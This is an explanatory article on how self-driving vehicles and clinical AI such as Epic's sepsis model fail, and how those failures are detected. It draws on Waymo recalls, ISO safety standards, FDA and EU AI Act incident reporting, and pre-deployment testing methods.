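# Self-driving vehicles: the stakes of AI failure and how failures are detected

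## What a self-driving vehicle does and what counts as a failure

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis (robotaxis) commercially in 11 US markets and claims more than half a million trips a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). People also call a car self-driving when it steers itself but its driver has to keep watching the road. Engineers and regulators treat that as a different product, because a human still has to notice when something goes wrong.

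### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The usual scale has six levels and comes from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) builds the scale on the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, watching for hazards, planning a lane change, signalling. Choosing the destination lies outside it. The international standards organisation, ISO (2022), sets out the levels in its standard ISO 21448 by who does what:

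| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
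| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it at all times. At Level 3 and above, the system also monitors the road and is called an automated driving system (ADS). *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The definition includes prototypes, systems that work only on certain roads, and systems in vehicles with a safety operator on board.

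A test car with an employee behind the wheel can therefore count as an automated driving system (ADS), while a private car doing much the same on the same street counts only as driver assistance. An onlooker could not tell them apart. SAE assigns the roles according to how the system is designed, whatever the people in the car actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, though a negligent one. One car may have several features, and the level applies to whichever is active. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only for an instant and then leaves the driving to whoever was doing it before.

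The operating conditions in the table's last column are called the operational design domain (ODD). They are the conditions for which the developer specified the system, such as particular roads, hours, weather and a top speed. ISO also includes the condition of the system itself, including how well its sensors can perceive, so a stationary car could leave its ODD if ice covered a sensor.

A vehicle that cannot safely continue needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which in practice is a stable, stopped state. At Level 3, a user may take over before the vehicle has to stop. At Level 4, the vehicle has to reach this state on its own. Stopping can also cause problems. IBTimes UK reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025.

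### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road from behind a parked van. In the usual design, the system handles this in five stages, which it repeats many times a second.

A self-driving vehicle first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, radar times radio echoes, and lidar times laser pulses. While a van hides a pedestrian, none of these sensors picks up anything useful about them. When a shoulder and a leg appear past the bumper, the sensors might record a small patch of pixels and a handful of laser returns.

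Perception turns that patch into an object. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), divides perception into a low level, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, and a high level, which assembles them into objects and a scene. Convolutional neural networks do much of the extraction, using filters learned from large collections of images rather than written by hand. Perception's final output might be "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left", with a confidence score.

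Prediction then gives probabilities to what the pedestrian may do over the next few seconds, such as walking on, stopping or turning back. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, perhaps hard braking in the lane, perhaps braking and moving over if the next lane is free. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. (Some developers train one network across several of these stages, which blurs the boundaries but leaves the same work to do.)

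Errors travel down this chain. If perception takes the leg for a blowing plastic bag, prediction has no walker to extrapolate, and the later stages can execute a bad plan flawlessly. Delays add up as well. A car travelling at speed *v* covers the distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

before it stops, where *t* is the time from the first visible sign to the first braking and *a* is the deceleration. Take half a second for *t* and 7 metres per second squared for *a*, roughly hard braking on a dry road. At 17 mph the car needs about 8 metres, almost half of which it covers before the brakes bite. At 40 mph it needs about 32.

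The 17 mph figure comes from a real crash in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) gives the company's account, in which the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before contact. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the impact carried less than an eighth of the energy it would have had without braking. Whether anything in the system failed depends on when the child first became visible, how long the five stages took, and whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a double-parked car near a school. Waymo maintains that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Two federal agencies were still investigating in November.

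### Broken parts, inadequate designs and learned errors

A car can hit a pedestrian for quite different reasons, and ISO treats them in different documents.

A self-driving vehicle can fail because something in it has broken. For example, a forward camera may lose power, and a pedestrian may then step out on the side that only this camera covered. ISO 26262, the standard for "functional safety", covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as a programming bug in every copy of the software. Engineers using it rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that hardly anyone could control it). In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the hazard's level depends only on the sum of the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest requirements,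 and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower sums call for only ordinary quality management. A hazard can therefore score low because a driver could easily correct it, but that reasoning weakens as the human does less of the driving.

Every part may also work as built and still be inadequate for the situation. In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reached an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the ADS classified the stop signal correctly and the car stopped before the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. Once they had passed, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of view.

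ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases like this. A functional insufficiency is the underlying weakness, which can be in the specification, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes the weakness, which here is the traffic between the car and the officer.

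In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a document devoted to errors of learned components. Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example of such an error in a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes an ordinary road for the similar-looking motorway nearby and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path and leaves its lane. Their analysis traces the mistake to a possible flaw in what the network learned. Under ISO 26262, the hazard scores 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, a sum of 6, so it requires only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for further assessment of the remaining risk. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a team could follow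 ISO 26262 correctly and still overlook the danger.

The documents overlap, so learned errors should not be treated as a separate class. ISO also lists the insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448, and it describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a tailoring or extension of both older standards. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a method for tracing errors back to data and training. It also acknowledges that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead argue for each project that the risk is acceptably low, in what engineers call a safety case.

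How a failure can be detected depends heavily on its cause. A dead camera usually leaves a trace, such as missing data, that the car's own diagnostics can find. The robotaxi at the intersection had no faulty part for diagnostics to find. A network that has learned the wrong thing may even assign high confidence to its error, so a person or system with another source of information has to catch it.

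### Failures without a crash

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Much dangerous driving does not meet this definition. Waymo robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026, according to Tiền Phong. They hit nothing and nobody was hurt, but Waymo still filed a recall, the US procedure for remedying a safety defect. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses, including one while a student was still in the road.

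Such events count as failures because luck decides much of what follows. ISO separates the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle from the circumstances that turn it into harm, and one can write the relation as a product:

P(harm) = P(behaviour) × P(someone in the way, given the behaviour) × P(no escape, given someone in the way)

Only the first factor describes the driving system. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker is in the car's path in one of every 50 closed-lane entries, and that half of those workers cannot get out of the way and are injured. A regulator who counts only injuries will then record, on average, one event for every hundred entries. NHTSA accordingly reserves the right to open defect investigations over incidents without a crash.

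A self-driving vehicle can also be in a crash without having failed. For example, a robotaxi that another driver rear-ends at a red light quite possibly had no failure of its own.

### Detection channels, misses and false alarms

A detection channel is a route by which a sign of failure reaches someone or something able to act on it. It has five properties: what it observes, the threshold at which an observation becomes a signal, who or what receives the signal, how long the signal takes to arrive, and what action follows. A channel is of little use if any of these is missing or inadequate, as when nobody reviews a perfect recording or a warning arrives after the impact.

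Abbaspour and colleagues sketch a channel in which all five are easy to see. At least five times a second, software computes a confidence score for the car being inside its ODD. If the score falls below 0.80, a request for a safe state reaches the driving system within 100 milliseconds, and the car alerts the driver and slows down. Since up to 200 milliseconds can pass between scores, the request may arrive as late as 300 milliseconds after conditions change, by which time a car at 65 mph has travelled nearly 9 metres. The researchers offer these values as a proof of concept and have not tested them on a road.

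Any such check can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, which means flagging a failure when nothing is wrong. ISO gives an example of a false alarm in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on an open highway, endangering any vehicle behind it. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing because their meaning depends on what the check is meant to detect. Abbaspour and colleagues call it a false positive when the software wrongly finds the car inside its ODD, but for a monitor meant to catch departures from the ODD, the same error is a miss.

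Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 0.85, the monitor would miss fewer real departures but interrupt more good drives. Even a small error rate would be a burden because the monitor runs constantly. At five scores a second, it would produce 180,000 scores in ten hours, and 1,800 of them would be wrong even if it were right 99% of the time. On a trip spent almost entirely inside the ODD, nearly all of those errors would be false alarms, about one every 20 seconds. Drivers would not tolerate that, so the Qualcomm proposal adds a much stricter limit of one false classification in ten hours.

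Slower channels also have thresholds, though people set them with more discretion, and one event can pass through several channels at different speeds. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that after a robotaxi entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day and initiated a recall four days later. After the May collision at the officer's intersection, Waymo took until 6 November to complete the software update and until 19 November to file the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

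The table puts the main channels in rough order of delay.

| Channel | What it observes | Threshold | Who receives the signal | Delay | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the vehicle | Sensor health, confidence scores, limits of the ODD | Preset values | The driving system | Milliseconds to seconds | Slowing, takeover alert or minimal risk condition |
| Safety driver or remote assistant | The road, or images and queries from the vehicle | Human judgement | The vehicle, later the developer | Seconds | Takeover, or advice to the vehicle |
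| Testing before deployment | Behaviour in simulation, on tracks and on supervised drives | Pass criteria | The developer | Hours to months, before driverless service | Redesign or delayed release |
| Operating limits | Incidents, weather, road conditions | Judgement of the company or regulator | The fleet operator | Same day to weeks | Withdrawal from certain roads or conditions |
| Crash reports | Crashes with the system engaged | Legal reporting criteria | NHTSA | Five days, or until the middle of the next month | Follow-up questions, possible investigation |
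| Defect investigations and recalls | Patterns across incidents | Unreasonable risk to safety | NHTSA and the manufacturer | Days to many months | Remedy, often a software update |
| Crash statistics | Crashes per mile against a human benchmark | Statistical confidence | Companies, regulators, researchers | Months to years | Revised estimate of overall safety |
| Safety case reviews | Evidence behind each safety claim | A claim without adequate support | The developer and assessors | Months to years | Revised argument, or a halt to deployment |

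## Why AI failures cost more in transport, health care and other critical sectors

The delays in the table above would hardly matter if every AI failure were as mild as a bad film recommendation. A streaming service can recommend the wrong films for a week, notice that people watch less, and put things right by recommending better ones. When a robotaxi misjudges a pedestrian, the harm is done within seconds and no software update reverses it. One can write the difference as a rough product:

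expected harm before a fix = *r* × *N* × *s* × *T*

Here *r* is the number of harmful errors per system per day, *N* the number of systems in use, *s* the average harm from one error, and *T* the number of days until someone notices the problem and stops it. Faster detection shortens *T*. In critical sectors *s* is large and *N* often is too, so a delay that would be harmless elsewhere can do serious harm.

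Severe harm is worse when it cannot be undone. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can release it the next day, but death and brain damage are permanent, so a developer cannot treat the first few cases as a low-stakes way to find faults.

Many of the people at risk have also never agreed to the risk. A robotaxi can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the passenger who chose to ride in it. Hospital patients have little say in which software the hospital uses. This lack of consent affects the detection of failures as well as fairness, because patients who do not know that software played a part in their treatment are unlikely to report its errors.

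The supervisor of a self-driving car travelling at 40 mph has a second or two to intervene, while a doctor may have several hours to respond to a patient's worsening infection. The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the patient.

Automation alone does not create these problems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway in London, which runs without drivers and has a good safety record. Barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control the traffic, so its designers could list most of the situations a train would face. A robotaxi drives among people who may act unpredictably, and nobody can completely specify its goal. A human driver going from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. In a robotaxi, a machine makes those decisions, and it has often learned from examples, in which case no engineer wrote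 its objective down directly.

### The same error in one car and in a thousand

Suppose that a driving system makes one dangerous mistake per million miles and that each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A single car would make one mistake every 20 years, on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars with the same software would drive 50 million miles a year and make 50 mistakes, or about one a week. A thousand unrelated human drivers with the same mileage and error rate would also make 50.

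When cars share software, their mistakes tend to happen together. If 1,000 human drivers meet a new kind of temporary road sign, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading it, the expected number of misreadings is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If the 1,000 cars instead share software that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unable to read the sign, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of no misreadings and a 0.1% chance of 1,000.

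Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, since each car sees the sign from a different distance and in different light. If *n* cars each err with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two cars, the variance of the total number of errors is

Var = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.001, the variance is about 1 when errors are independent and about 999 when they always coincide. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance eleven times as large as it is with independent errors. Ambulance services and repair crews can cope much more easily with failures spread over a year than with the same number in one morning.

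The bunching also makes a clean record less reassuring. In the example with fully shared software, an inspector who checked the fleet after each of 999 new signs might well find no errors at all, and the next sign could still defeat every car. Sharing has a real advantage too. A fault that engineers find in one car is a fault they have found in all of them, and one update can remove it everywhere, which nobody can do for a thousand human drivers. (A bad update spreads just as fast, and a shared dependency can stall many cars at once.)

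### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals also run copies of the same software. Epic, which sells electronic health-record systems, held 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. It supplies customers with several predictive models, including one that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

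Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, about 7%. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was therefore 33%, and only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) were flagged by the model after clinicians had failed to give them antibiotics in time.

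The Michigan team also found the model much less accurate overall than Epic had reported, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 rather than 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis onset as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict what clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one that US health authorities use, and they excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. AUCs in outside tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient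 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. The second version, released in 2022, uses a different method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. (Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 test.) Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site and threshold. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025.

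Most of its alarms are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. The share of flagged patients who really have the condition, called the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (*q* × sensitivity) / [*q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × (1 − specificity)]

where *q* is the proportion of patients with the condition and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model leaves alone. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, *q* was 1.8%, and at a threshold that caught 60% of cases the specificity was 96%. Out of 1,000 patients, 18 would have sepsis and the model would flag 11 of them. It would also flag 39 of the other 982. About four alarms in five would be false, which is close to what Wong and colleagues measured there. Across the four sites, the true share of flagged encounters ranged from 13% to 26%. Counting each score separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case that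 developed within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of interruptions but does not make the alerts any more accurate.

The researchers chose the 60% so that they could compare the sites, and it is not a finding about how many cases hospitals now catch. Reaching it took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so an alarm could perform very differently at a hospital that copied another's setting. The researchers also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and including them in the total would lower the 60% to between 42% and 54%.

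### Why a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a collision

A collision is easier to detect than a missed case of sepsis. It happens at a particular time and place, and it leaves a dented car, usually a witness, and often an injured person who wants to know what happened. When an AI system misses sepsis, no alarm sounds and the patient gets sicker. The error is hard to detect because some patients get sicker whatever their doctors decide, and if the patient dies, the death certificate will name the infection as the cause.

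Researchers who look for misses face the same difficulty. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis from hospital records, counting an infection as suspected only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whom both the model and the staff overlooked were therefore never counted as sepsis cases, although these are the most dangerous misses. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring.

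It may also be impossible to tell from a single case whether a prediction was wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time would have nothing to report. To detect the problem, someone has to collect the predictions and compare them with the outcomes once these are known.

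Clinicians may also respond to a poor tool by ignoring it. Babic and colleagues describe how this could happen with software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Doctors who find it useless may work around it and tell nobody, since uselessness is not normally a reportable fault. By contrast, a car that keeps braking for no reason gets complaints from its passengers and the drivers behind it.

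### What reaches the US device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that use AI. Its main record of harm is a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Reporting is optional for doctors, patients and carers, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. The naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI, so finding reports about AI devices takes a lot of manual work.

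Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for the most-reported devices without AI. Most of the reports were about two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar. These products could be unusually faulty, or their manufacturers could equally be unusually conscientious about reporting. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

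The reports often lack the details needed for an investigation. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The classifications can also mislead. Two reports recorded a death, but in both the reporter had said that the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis came back negative, and the patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software, but a simple count of injuries would have attributed this injury to the AI.

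The reports might at least give warning of recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers published in 18 European countries.

| Where Ren and colleagues found reports | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
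| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Reports are clearly informative when they exist, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices had none in either source. Either the problems with those devices were found some other way, or the search missed the reports. It matched devices by product and manufacturer name, which will have missed some. The median recall came 458 days after authorisation. Among the recalled devices with reports, problems with how people used the device were slightly more common than software faults, which suggests that testing the algorithm alone would not have been enough.

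### Near misses in aviation

The databases for medical devices also contain few near misses. *From model failure to system harm* discusses 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described a near miss. In most activities near misses far outnumber injuries, so the low figure probably reflects who files reports and why.

Aviation had a similar gap until the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance and chart allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

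The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by setting up a scheme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may telephone for details before they remove the names. They then warn the FAA and the industry of hazards and add the anonymous account to a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

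Reporting to the scheme is voluntary, so the number of reports about a hazard is a poor measure of how common it is. The scheme also depends on someone noticing a near miss and having a reason to report it. A nurse could do this for a sepsis alarm, but a driverless robotaxi has no crew. Its sensors may record a close call in detail, and the operating company then has to find the event in its data and decide whether to tell anyone.

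### Cascades in electricity supply

A power grid adds another danger, which is that one failure can cause the next. Suppose that five lines share a load of 400 units equally and each can carry 100. Each line then carries 80. If one fails, the other four carry 100 each and just cope. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to carry 133 each, and protective switches disconnect them to prevent damage. Two failures have become five. (In a real grid the load does not divide equally, but overloads spread in much the same way.)

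On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. That afternoon, several power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and shut down. The alarm software in the local control room had already stopped working, but the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. They missed their chance to reduce the load before the overloads spread across the region. The alarm software was a conventional program with a programming fault, not AI, but the blackout shows how much damage can follow when a monitoring system fails unnoticed while the equipment it monitors is also failing.

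Grid operators plan to survive the loss of any single large component, which protects them well against independent faults but poorly against simultaneous ones. If neighbouring operators all used the same AI model to forecast demand, and it underestimated demand during a heatwave that affected them all, each would be short of power when the others had none to spare. In this hypothetical case, the errors would be correlated, as in the fleet example, and the network would amplify them.

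### How the EU AI Act treats critical sectors

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things.

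These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

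The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Omnibus's preamble excludes systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation. Whether a system counts therefore depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for public authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if the remaining standards are late too.

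Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
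- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or ten if someone may have died, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The limit is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident has no category for near misses, so providers would not normally report a failure that happened to cause no harm.

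Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as it is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. On the most natural reading, the duty applies to almost nobody until December 2027.

Article 73 will also cover fewer incidents than its wording suggests. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, the Commission's draft would limit Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leave other incidents to the sector's own system. The Act itself makes the same exception for medical devices. If an AI device in a European hospital missed a diagnosis and the patient died, the manufacturer would normally report the death under medical-device law. Whether anyone noticed the AI's role would depend on the same kind of report that Babic and colleagues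 found inadequate in the United States.

Cars fall almost entirely outside the scheme. Products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Vehicle-approval law is in Section B, so the requirements reach manufacturers only through the sector's own rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account, and these articles have applied since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

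For now, the requirements for a driverless car come from type approval, in which an authority certifies a type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it. The European Union (2026) amended these rules in Regulation 2026/481. The ADS of a fully automated vehicle must meet technical specifications, and the approval authority or its technical service assesses whether it does. A fatal robotaxi crash in Europe would therefore fall under vehicle law, which has its own monitoring and reporting duties, and Article 73 would not apply.

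### What delay costs

The fair comparison for an AI system in a critical sector is with the people or older systems that would otherwise do the work. Human drivers fall asleep, drink and look at their phones, and clinicians miss sepsis. If the AI system is safer, waiting until it is nearly perfect also harms people, because the more dangerous alternative stays in use.

Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and that an ADS would cause 0.8. If the ADS could take over 10 billion miles of driving a year, delaying it by a year would lead to 20 more deaths. If its true rate were 1.2, the same delay would prevent 20 deaths. Nobody knows the true rate precisely before a large deployment, and the statistics on whether robotaxis already crash less than people do are easy to misread in several ways. The average also leaves out the clustering of failures described above. A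 city might reasonably prefer a slightly higher but steady number of deaths to a small chance of a thousand simultaneous failures, though this preference gets harder to defend as the gap in average safety grows.

The sepsis model gives some idea of the stakes in health care. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. If each hour of delay raises mortality by about 4%, these early alerts could reduce deaths considerably, but only if staff act on them. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

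Caution about a new system can also mean keeping a worse one in use. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model in August 2025, almost three years after the second came out. Some of the delay may be justified, because the new version's performance varies between hospitals and each should check it on its own patients, but alarms still depend on the weaker model while they do so.

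## Testing before deployment: simulation, test tracks and supervised driving

Recordings of past drives are less useful for testing a driving system than past patients' records are for testing a hospital's sepsis model. The driving system's braking and steering change what other people on the road do next, and a recording cannot show how they would have responded. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test, starting with cheap ones that endanger nobody and finishing with slow ones that put the public at some risk. The UN rules of June 2026 also require a mix of simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026).

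| Step | Failures it can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the ODD | Conditions for which nobody has decided what the car should do | Errors in how the software drives |
| Deriving scenarios | Gaps and contradictions in the requirements | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous situations, including after a fault | Failures that depend on something the simulator omits or gets wrong |
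| Test track | Problems with real brakes, tyres, sensors and delays | Failures that depend on the variety of real streets and people |
| Supervised driving on public roads | Situations missing from the list of scenarios | Very rare failures, and what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only without a supervisor or with many cars | Failures too rare to show up in the miles driven so far |

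### From operating conditions to scenarios

Suppose a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) covers city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. Engineers turn this description into scenarios, each specifying the road, the weather, the other road users and how they move over a few seconds. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility* (Deshmukh, Könighofer et al., 2024) reports on a seminar where one speaker treated scenarios as samples of the ODD. His list of research problems included how well a set of samples covers an ODD.

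The pedestrian behind the parked van can become a scenario with three adjustable parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian steps out. With ten values for each, there are 1,000 variants. With ten parameters, there would be ten billion variants, and simulating them at 20 seconds each would take one computer more than 6,000 years. Testers generally choose the parameters themselves, without drawing directly on crash records, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026).

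Each scenario also needs a pass criterion, and traffic law does not always provide a usable one. Patricia Derler of the robotaxi company Zoox told the seminar about an Austrian rule against driving fast enough to dirty other road users. She also asked whether a car should always assume that a pedestrian on the pavement might jump in front of it. Testers have to decide which pedestrians the car should make this assumption about, because it could hardly drive past a busy pavement if it made it about all of them and would be dangerous if it made it about none.

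Writing such criteria can expose a weakness before any software runs. If engineers had asked how long a police officer's stop signal remains valid once traffic hides the officer, they might have prevented the Waymo collision of May 2026.

### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can feed the sensor data from a recorded drive to a new version of the software. If the old version detected a pedestrian late, they can see whether the new one detects the same pedestrian sooner. This works well for perception, because the engineers can compare each detection with what was really there.

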